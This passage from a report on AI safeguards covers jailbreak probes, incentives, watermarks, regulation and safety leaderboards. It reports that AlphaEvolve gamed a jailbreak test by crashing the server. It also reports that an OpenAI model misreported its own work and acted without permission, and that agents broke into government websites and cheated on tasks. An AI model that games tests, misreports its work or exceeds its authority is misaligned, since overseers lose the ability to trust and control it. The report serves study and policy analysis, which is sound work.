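Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The new designs worked almost as well without that expense. Training and use differed in more than length, so the researchers also trained the probes on conversations with several turns and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They concluded that a probe needs both a good design and varied training data to work across many kinds of input.

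The researchers also had an AI system called AlphaEvolve try about 2,500 probe designs, and its best one performed about as well as theirs. When they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, it sometimes succeeded by writing text so long that the server crashed, because their test counted a missing answer as a successful attack. They changed the test to count a missing answer as a failed attack.

Finally, they combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the cases that were clearly attacks or clearly harmless and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. The combination had a lower error score than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, which makes sense when real attacks are rare. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the safer conclusion is that the two were about equally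 accurate.

### What the probes still missed

The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that started innocently and became harmful over several messages, and Flash missed 14%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised the harmful request inside a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

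The disguised requests took little effort to write. An earlier, more complicated procedure revised each attack in response to feedback, but it was not significantly better than asking Gemini once. An attacker with no special skill could do the same with any capable model that agreed to help.

False alarms remained a problem for security professionals. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. It also read only the user's input, so it could not detect harm that first appeared in the answer.

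Even Google's test only approximated real use, since its long prompts were artificial. Google still had good reason to deploy probes with these weaknesses, because they take almost no compute to run.

### Why outside researchers repeat these mistakes

Kramár and colleagues could train their probes on traffic from one Google product and test them on traffic from another, after removing personal information. University researchers normally have no access to such traffic. Outsiders also cannot read the internal states of a closed model, so they have to develop probes on models they can download.

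*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the data that only model developers have: logs of how people use the models, safety incident reports, the data used for later training, and internal test results. Outsiders know even less about products that other businesses build on these models. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely these businesses use safeguards, or how well.

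Researchers examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers addressed high-stakes issues that arise in use, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation and persuasion. They identified these topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some papers.

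The companies published a smaller share of this work than the universities did. If lack of data were the whole explanation, they should have published more. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise problems with their own products. Companies may also be doing the work and keeping it private.

Researchers often test cheaper models because running the strongest ones thousands of times is expensive. Most of the later tests of CaMeL used cheaper models, and Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, chose Luna partly for its low cost. The model's developer may also have replaced it by the time the paper appears.

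Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers standardised access to usage data, with legal protection for companies that disclose it. That would take time, and the data includes private conversations. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest easier steps, including offering more rewards to outsiders who find flaws and publishing outlines of how real systems fit together. Companies could also publish simple statistics about their traffic. A chart of prompt lengths would reveal no private information, and a probe researcher who saw it would have known to test long prompts.

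### When to test for the worst case

Researchers have good reason to test defences against powerful attackers, despite the complaint that such attackers are unrealistic. Criminals use easy tricks because they work. If a defence stops those tricks, some criminals will give up and others will try something harder. One expert can also publish a jailbreak that thousands of unskilled people then copy, so the skill of the average attacker may not matter much.

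The size of the possible harm matters too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies do not need models hardened against adversarial examples. Such models are usually less accurate on normal inputs, so the company has to weigh extra everyday mistakes against fewer successful attacks. Suppose every attack works on the normal model, while the hardened model does as well on attacks as on anything else. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving out the cost of training, the most accuracy the company should give up is

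z = kAp / (1 − p + kp)

If an attack costs the company no more than an ordinary mistake, k is 1 and z is A × p. With 95% accuracy and one attack in every 100 inputs, the company should then give up less than one percentage point of accuracy. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company should accept a loss of up to 8.7 points. If it costs 100 times as much, the limit is 48 points, and the company should probably consider whether to use the model at all.

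Raff and colleagues accept that the answer changes when attacks are frequent or very damaging. A bank may recover money it lent by mistake, but not money a fraudster has already moved abroad. For help with weapons of mass destruction, k is enormous, which is why Anthropic paid skilled people to attack its classifiers rather than relying on a fixed list of attacks.

For a spam filter or a shopping agent, worst-case testing might lead a company to reject a cheap defence that stops most real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. Where the worst case does matter, researchers have to test the right one. A test that gives the attacker a full copy of the model but allows only slight changes to each pixel does not represent the worst case for any real system.

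### What a useful test would report

A single success rate is not enough for a company to decide whether to deploy a safeguard. At FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, the researcher Stephan Rabanser pointed out that aviation and nuclear engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy figure.

A useful report on a defence would first state what access the attackers had, how many attempts they could make, and how many hours and dollars they spent. It would list the kinds of attack that were tested and the kinds left out. It would give results for a fixed set of attacks, so that readers can compare defences, and separate results for people or programs that adapted to the defence. Each result needs a baseline from the same model without the defence, so that a buyer can tell whether the model or the defence stopped the attacks.

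Research tests should use a current model and a realistic amount of computing. Noam Brown of OpenAI told the workshop that GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a hacking test and its predecessor scored 79%, although GPT-5.5 was much better in actual use. The older model had been thinking for longer before it answered. Brown recommends testing at several levels of computing, because a model that looks harmless when tested with little computing may be dangerous when given more.

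When a system has several safeguards, the report should show what each safeguard stops on its own. FAR.AI's testers now rarely get past every layer of a leading closed model. But they often find that all the layers except one fail, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system.

Studies should report results for harmless use in as much detail as results for attacks. They should include the overhead, the share of ordinary tasks that users can still complete, and separate false-positive rates for everyday requests, specialists' questions, long prompts and long conversations. The selected Gemini probe had an overall error score of 2.64%, which doesn't show that it missed 3% of long attacks and 42% of disguised ones.

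The report should also give the number of attempts behind each percentage. If none of 40 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and an attacker who can automate the attempts needs only one to work.

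## Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

A company may leave a cheap and accurate safeguard unused because the harm it prevents would fall on somebody else. The company's own benefit, b in the condition for adoption, is then close to zero. This problem affects researchers and small firms as well as leading AI companies, and economists and computer scientists have studied it in ordinary software since about 2000.

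### Bank fraud and insecure computers

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses fraud at cash machines to show how much it matters who bears a loss. In the US, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

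The countries surely differed in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole gap. But if the US banks had simply been richer or more worried about crime, you would expect them to have spent more. According to Anderson, they spent their money on measures that worked because they would have to pay for the failures.

People who let an AI agent pay their bills could end up like the British bank customers. The provider chooses the agent's defences and probably holds the most useful records. If a prompt injection gets the agent to pay a stranger, a user who has to prove that the agent was at fault will usually fail, and the provider then has less reason to improve the agent.

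People have even less motive to prevent harm to strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but not $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from the same period to treat an insecure computer like a smoky coal fire, whose owner isn't charged for the pollution it causes. Its proponents wanted a market in vulnerability credits, modelled on carbon credits.

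A filter against prompt injection helps protect the customer who pays for the agent, so that customer has some reason to pay for the filter too. Customers have less reason to pay for a filter against requests for malware, because the victims are strangers. Similarly, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off, it benefited from the test results, while the resulting break-in harmed Hugging Face.

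Anthropic built its costly early classifiers mainly to protect the public from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although this reasoning alone implies that AI companies should spend much more on prompt injection than on weapons filters. A company that bears only a small share of an enormous loss could still lose a lot of money, and Anthropic had also made public commitments.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

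A market can also fail when the buyer bears all the harm. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons are left, and once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000.

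Something similar could happen with AI agents. In this invented example, a business would pay $30 a month for an agent that resists prompt injection and $20 for one that does not. It can't tell them apart and thinks half the agents on sale are resistant, so it offers the average of $25. If the resistant agent costs $27 a month to provide, its maker loses $2 a month on each customer and drops the protection. Buyers learn to expect vulnerable agents and offer $20, so nobody sells the resistant agent, even though it is worth $3 a month more to customers than it costs to provide.

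Customers have trouble judging how well a safeguard works, partly because good and bad safeguards can get the same score on an old benchmark. They notice delays and wrongly refused requests within days, but they may never learn how many attacks a filter stopped.

Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but it works badly if the seller chooses the evaluator. Under an early US scheme known as the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Later schemes had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory. According to Anderson, vendors then shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer rules and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are the most likely to have gone wrong. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports similar concern about close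 ties between some AI evaluators and the industry, and about their shared pool of investors and funders.

### Attack papers and defence papers

University researchers also do work that mostly benefits others. A researcher who spends a year making a defence easy to install helps every company that uses it, but may not get a single publication from the work.

Zhang looked for signs of this in the papers cited by 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals than at AI ones. The table also gives totals of Zhang's figures for each survey, which count a paper once for each survey that cites it.

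| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| All 16 surveys, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the survey on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

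The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. Leaving out one survey can bring it close to even or raise it to nearly two to one. The evidence for a majority of attack papers is stronger at security conferences, because Zhang found one at all four leading security conferences. At several leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

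Zhang argues that novelty is easier to show with an attack than with a defence. An attack paper needs only one new failure, and every new model is a new target. A defence paper has to show that a method withstands many attacks on many models without making the models much worse, and a later attack can still defeat the method. Steady improvements to an existing defence are also harder to present as a discovery.

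Anderson used invented numbers to illustrate how lopsided the work itself can be. A program has a million bugs, and testers need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which is only 1% of them, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly still there. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the rates he states imply the smaller figures, which make his case stronger.)

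Zhang says the gap widened as the field grew between 2017 and 2022, when researchers had already mapped several kinds of attack in detail. This is a reply to the possibility that a young field should study threats before it builds defences.

A more serious objection is that researchers have already published plenty of defences, and that too little work goes into turning them into products. Zhang partly agrees, since some defences need new hardware or careful tuning that no academic paper will provide. But if companies do all of this work in private, outsiders cannot learn from it or check it.

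Zhang's own counts support the objection. Certified robustness accounts for 162 of the 563 defence citations, or 29%, but is still mostly confined to research. Another 126 defence papers would have made the two totals equal, but if they had been like the existing 518, most would probably have gone unused too. Giving researchers credit for maintaining code, or for retesting old defences on new models, would address the problem more directly than publishing more papers. Zhang does not say how to design such incentives.

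### Ordinary companies between 2020 and 2023

Most companies that use AI do not build leading models. The main studies of how these companies protect their systems date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly cover software that makes predictions or sorts data, such as sales forecasting tools. The studies describe that period better than they describe companies that run chatbots and agents today.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important, but only six were ready to assign anyone to work on it. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One analyst, who worried more about phishing and malware, said attacks on AI models looked "futuristic".

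Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, and some organisations expected their suppliers to handle security. Buyers who assume they are already protected don't pay extra for protection, and neither do the buyers in Akerlof's market, who suspect that quality is poor.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely. Organisations that had experienced an incident or expected one had more protective measures in place. Organisation size made no significant difference. Incidents may persuade companies to invest in protection, but companies with more protection may also be better at noticing incidents.

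Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied why data scientists and engineers do not put defences in place. Of the 21 they interviewed, all but one had no defences, and nearly half had never heard of the attacks that defences are meant to stop. Even those who knew about the attacks usually had nobody in charge of the problem. One called it the security programmer's job, another said a bug would be a matter for web developers, and a third thought the owner of the company would be responsible for a breach.

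The interviewees also described pressure to put accuracy and deadlines first. One who built financial models said a bank would not accept lower accuracy, so security staff would have to adapt. Another, who worked on defence intelligence with expert colleagues and regularly saw attacks, estimated that an adequate defence would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

The researchers recruited interviewees through a freelancing website, so the sample may not be typical. Still, none of the interviewees monitored their models for attacks. A company that doesn't monitor for attacks could be suffering more harm than it thinks and would have no way to find out.

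The companies may also have been right to spend little. In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of practitioners reported that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five of the 139 described a clear attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. If attacks were that rare, ignoring them was not necessarily a market failure, and the money was better spent on preventing phishing.

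Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. They recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the paper adds less new evidence than its date suggests. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on AI. A background in machine learning made no significant difference, but ten of the 12 had worked in the field, so the survey could hardly have detected one. About two thirds thought that security measures would mainly hurt accuracy, much as the bank's modeller had feared.

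Companies now rely more on models they did not build, so it makes more sense for them to leave security to the supplier. Nearly half of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed did this. Leaving security to suppliers works only if they have a reason to provide it, so the leading companies' choices matter more than they did in 2020.

### Two text watermarks

A watermark in AI-generated text mostly helps people who did not pay for the model, such as teachers who want to know whether a student wrote an essay. Some paying customers do not want others to know that their text is AI-generated.

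In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a text watermark for ChatGPT but held it back for about a year. The detector was 99.9% effective when given enough text. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in 2023, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users the company surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

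People often say they will use a product less and then carry on as before, so the real loss would probably have been smaller. OpenAI gave other reasons for its caution. Users could remove the watermark, for example by having another model reword the text, and the company feared the tool would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

Google added its SynthID watermark to text from the Gemini app in May 2024, despite the same technical weakness. That October, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had tested it on about 20 million Gemini answers, and that users rated the marked answers as highly as unmarked ones.

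Google's trial showed that the watermark did not make answers noticeably worse, while OpenAI surveyed users about whether they would mind being caught. Gemini users had little reason to worry about being caught in 2024, because Google had not given teachers a public tool for detecting Gemini's text. Google could also rely on its large search and advertising business, whereas OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT.

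Both companies have since extended their labelling. By November 2025, Google said it had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID, including images, audio and video, and it let Gemini users check whether an image came from its models. OpenAI put visible marks on videos from its Sora app in 2025, but by the end of that year it had not announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text.

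### Competition and the labs' costly choices

Competition can discourage other safeguards too. Anderson wrote that the software industry's habit of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational. A program with many users attracts more, and those users find it expensive to leave, so an early lead can last for years. Strong security also makes it harder for outside programmers to write the applications that help a new platform win.

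Mills describes similar pressure on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and the labs will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending. They also have to keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. These pressures give the companies a motive to neglect safety, but they don't show that the companies have done so. Others whom Mills cites think the risk of being sued or prosecuted over unsafe products discourages such neglect.

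In the autumn of 2026, two companies made choices that put them at a disadvantage. One was Moonshot, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its last one.

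The effect may not be permanent either. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stages of training. If Moonshot removed the material only from those stages, other people could probably restore some of the lost skill with further training. Filtering the original training data would have been harder to undo, but it would have meant building a new base model.

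Moonshot had few alternatives to limiting the model's hacking ability, because the company cannot screen requests once people run a model on their own computers. Baptista (2026) noted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that fears of AI-powered hacking were also growing, and a serious attack with a Kimi model would have been bad for business. Moonshot seems to have sacrificed little commercially, since most customers want a coding model for writing software. In early December, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro led downloadable models on an independent index of general ability.

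OpenAI risked more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission.

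The timing probably influenced the decision. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a model with the same fault that week would have been hard to defend.

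The delay turned out to be short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). OpenAI could not have been sure of that in September, so the decision was riskier than it looks in hindsight.

### What separates the adopted safeguards from the rejected one

Astra's faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. An agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and the customer may well notice. Holding Astra back was partly ordinary quality control, which companies do even when they care only about their customers. A text watermark doesn't improve ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI doesn't have the same reason to add one.

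Google's watermark and Moonshot's filtering mainly protected people other than the companies' customers, and the typical customer lost little or nothing. Companies seem fairly willing to protect outsiders when their customers will not mind, which is encouraging for safeguards such as activation probes that add almost no cost or delay. They are less willing when a safeguard takes away something customers want. OpenAI's watermark would have done this to people who wanted to pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own.

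It also matters whether anyone can trace the harm. Investigators can often connect a break-in to a particular model and an identifiable victim, but nobody can add up the damage from millions of unmarked AI-written essays or determine how much of it came from ChatGPT rather than another chatbot.

With so few cases, other explanations are just as possible. OpenAI surveyed its users about the watermark in 2023, when it was a smaller company and AI agents were not yet breaking into other people's computers. The same managers might decide differently now. Moonshot and Google may also have had reasons they did not publish.

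OpenAI's survey suggests that the company would lose far less business by adding a watermark if every major chatbot had one. The users who objected said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, so they would have much less reason to switch if both had one. But no company can make its rivals add a watermark, and people who run downloaded models could still turn it off.

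## Regulation, liability and public testing

A government can require all chatbot companies to watermark their text, which no company can make its rivals do. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it, with extra time for systems already on sale. If regulators enforce the rule, a company has less reason to fear that adding a watermark will drive users to rivals without one, the risk OpenAI's survey pointed to in 2023.

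Outside pressure can change the condition for adoption in two ways. Liability raises b, the share of the harm that the firm itself bears. Other kinds of pressure add a new term, S:

b × H + S > R + I + F + U

S is the money a firm expects to lose by leaving the safeguard out, through fines, lost contracts or customers who choose a rival with a better safety record. In the earlier example, the filter would cost the maker of the email agent $1 million a year more than its expected benefit to the firm, so any S above $1 million a year would change the firm's decision.

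### Advice on memory safety

The US government tried advice first. In December 2023 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, joined the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries in asking software makers to publish plans for eliminating memory errors. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) describes such a plan as a way to show customers that a company takes responsibility for security. The same month, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2023) argued that add-on protections had made attacks harder only temporarily, and that 2023 was on track to set a record for known memory-safety exploits.

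CISA and the FBI later set a date of 1 January 2026. But *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024) notes that these were recommendations rather than mandatory rules, so S was close to zero. The main legal risk was indirect. Today's General Counsel's *New US Software Security Standards Target Critical Infrastructure Protection* warned that companies that ignored the advice could face more negligence claims, presumably because a court might treat the advice as a benchmark for reasonable care.

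CISA does not appear to have counted how many companies met the date, so the effect of the request is unknown. The best-known success, Android's move to Rust, began years before the request. Google said in 2024 that rewriting all of its hundreds of millions of lines of C++ would probably remain impractical.

The campaign continued after the change of administration in 2025, but with less support. Two officials who had led CISA's work on secure software left that April. In June, CISA and the NSA published a report that again recommended memory-safe languages, but accepted that gradual change might be more feasible than replacing all C and C++ code. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) also reports that lawmakers wrote a letter raising concerns about cuts to CISA's funding and staff, though the letter was about election security.

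As customers, governments can put more pressure on companies. From 2022, the White House told federal agencies to get software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it dropped the requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the statement, arguing that the old system had put compliance ahead of real security.

### Software liability in the EU

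The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns similar advice into law. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require any particular programming language.

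How the Act will apply to AI agents is less clear. It will bar makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and prompt injection is a known vulnerability that nobody has fully fixed. A very strict reading would keep most agents off the market, so regulators will probably have to decide how much protection is enough. The Act also mostly excludes services that people use only through a website, so it may cover an installed coding agent but not a chatbot in a browser.

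The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. This moves the EU somewhat closer to the American rule in Anderson's comparison of banks, under which the bank had to disprove a customer's complaint.

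But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. A customer whose agent pays a stranger could not claim under it, because the loss is purely financial. Hugging Face could not claim either, because only individuals can. The directive therefore raises b for a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but hardly changes it for the maker of the email agent.

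### The AI Act's new powers

Under the AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must identify and limit the dangers those models create. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A developer with yearly sales of $1 billion could be fined up to $30 million, so even a 1 in 30 chance each year of the full fine has an expected cost of $1 million a year.

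The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets inspectors demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission chooses the outside experts and checks whether they have had contracts with AI developers in the previous year. This should prevent the problem Anderson described in older security evaluations, where companies looked for the least demanding laboratory.

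In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. That could cost a company more than a fine. If it makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing two months of those sales would cut its yearly total by 3.3%.

The first cases are likely to concern the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked about external evaluation, monitoring of model use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said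 only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the law cover internal tests?

The Act exempts research, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the tests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which is when most of a developer's duties begin.

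Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. Another route, described in Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations, is to treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

One of the models involved in OpenAI's incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

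If the exemption covers these tests, the Act will apply to users' traffic, where both companies already ran safeguards, but not to the tests, for which they had switched the safeguards off. A company could even reduce its legal duties by not releasing its most dangerous model.

### Laws that require documents

In the US, California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with large computing bills, that penalty is small compared with the cost of some safeguards, such as Anthropic's first classifiers.

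A developer also breaks the California law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This rule makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Huxiu's commentary describes an Illinois law that goes further by covering a model's development as well as its release and requiring annual audits by outsiders.

Among these laws, only the EU's watermark rule specifies what kind of safeguard AI developers must use, and it leaves the choice of watermark to the company. The other rules require risk assessments, tests, reports and written policies, which the leading companies mostly had already. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025.

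Companies can also rewrite those policies. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Public grades evidently did not prevent the companies from weakening their commitments, although they might have weakened them further without the grades.

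### How a public score can help buyers

Test results may put more pressure on companies than grades for their policies, because test results show how a product behaves. They could also help with the lemons problem, in which buyers who cannot judge quality will not pay for it. With a reliable public score, customers in the earlier example would pay the full $30 a month for an agent that resists prompt injection, and its maker would earn $3 on each customer instead of losing $2.

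The score has to be fairly accurate for this to work. Suppose every resistant agent passes the test, but half of the vulnerable ones pass too. Two thirds of the agents that pass are then resistant, so a buyer who values a vulnerable agent at $20 would offer $26.67 for one that passes. A resistant agent costs $27 to provide, so its maker would drop the protection.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public leaderboard of safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 widely available jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

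| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would really cost. The differences between the models are far too large to be due to chance. According to Timm and colleagues, the weaker models could have resisted these attacks with publicly described methods that other developers already use. If so, the necessary research existed, but the developers of the weaker models had not adopted it.

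FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard, which lists attacks that a model should resist and lets the developer choose the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require any AI they buy to meet this standard. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for safeguards against chemical weapons or malware, however clear the leaderboard scores are, but a government requirement would give developers whose models fall short a commercial reason to improve them.

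### How companies can game a score

A developer could pass the Minimal Standard by training its model against little more than the listed techniques. The standard's first version leaves out adaptive attacks, which are usually the most effective against well-defended models. FAR.AI held some attacks back but shared an unredacted report with the developers so that they could fix the weaknesses. Sharing the report was responsible, but it makes later improvement on the same attacks less informative.

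The standard also sets no limit on false positives. A model that refused every question about chemistry would score very well on the chemical weapons part. Customers would soon complain, which gives developers a reason to avoid this, but a buyer who relied only on the leaderboard would not know that the model refused harmless questions.

In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the broader *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. It also tests for prompt injection, which buyers of AI agents have a direct reason to care about. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This makes the tests harder to game but harder for outsiders to check. Gray Swan also sells AI security services to some of the companies that might care about its results.

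One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Customers could immediately use these results to choose an agent.

Other scores need more careful interpretation. Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 99.7% chance against Neon. The real chances are probably lower, because a developer might ban the attacker first and repeated attempts often fail for the same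 reason. Still, Astra's lower rate per attempt may give much less protection against a persistent attacker than the fourfold difference suggests.

### A standards body for AI

In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

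No company wants to be the only one with a costly safeguard. A shared body could solve that problem, but it would also let the companies being tested influence the tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what the evaluators found. OpenAI also backs a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

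*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government has its own framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it. A secret test is harder to game and may influence the companies whose models it tests, but it cannot help buyers unless somebody publishes the results.

### Microsoft after the worms

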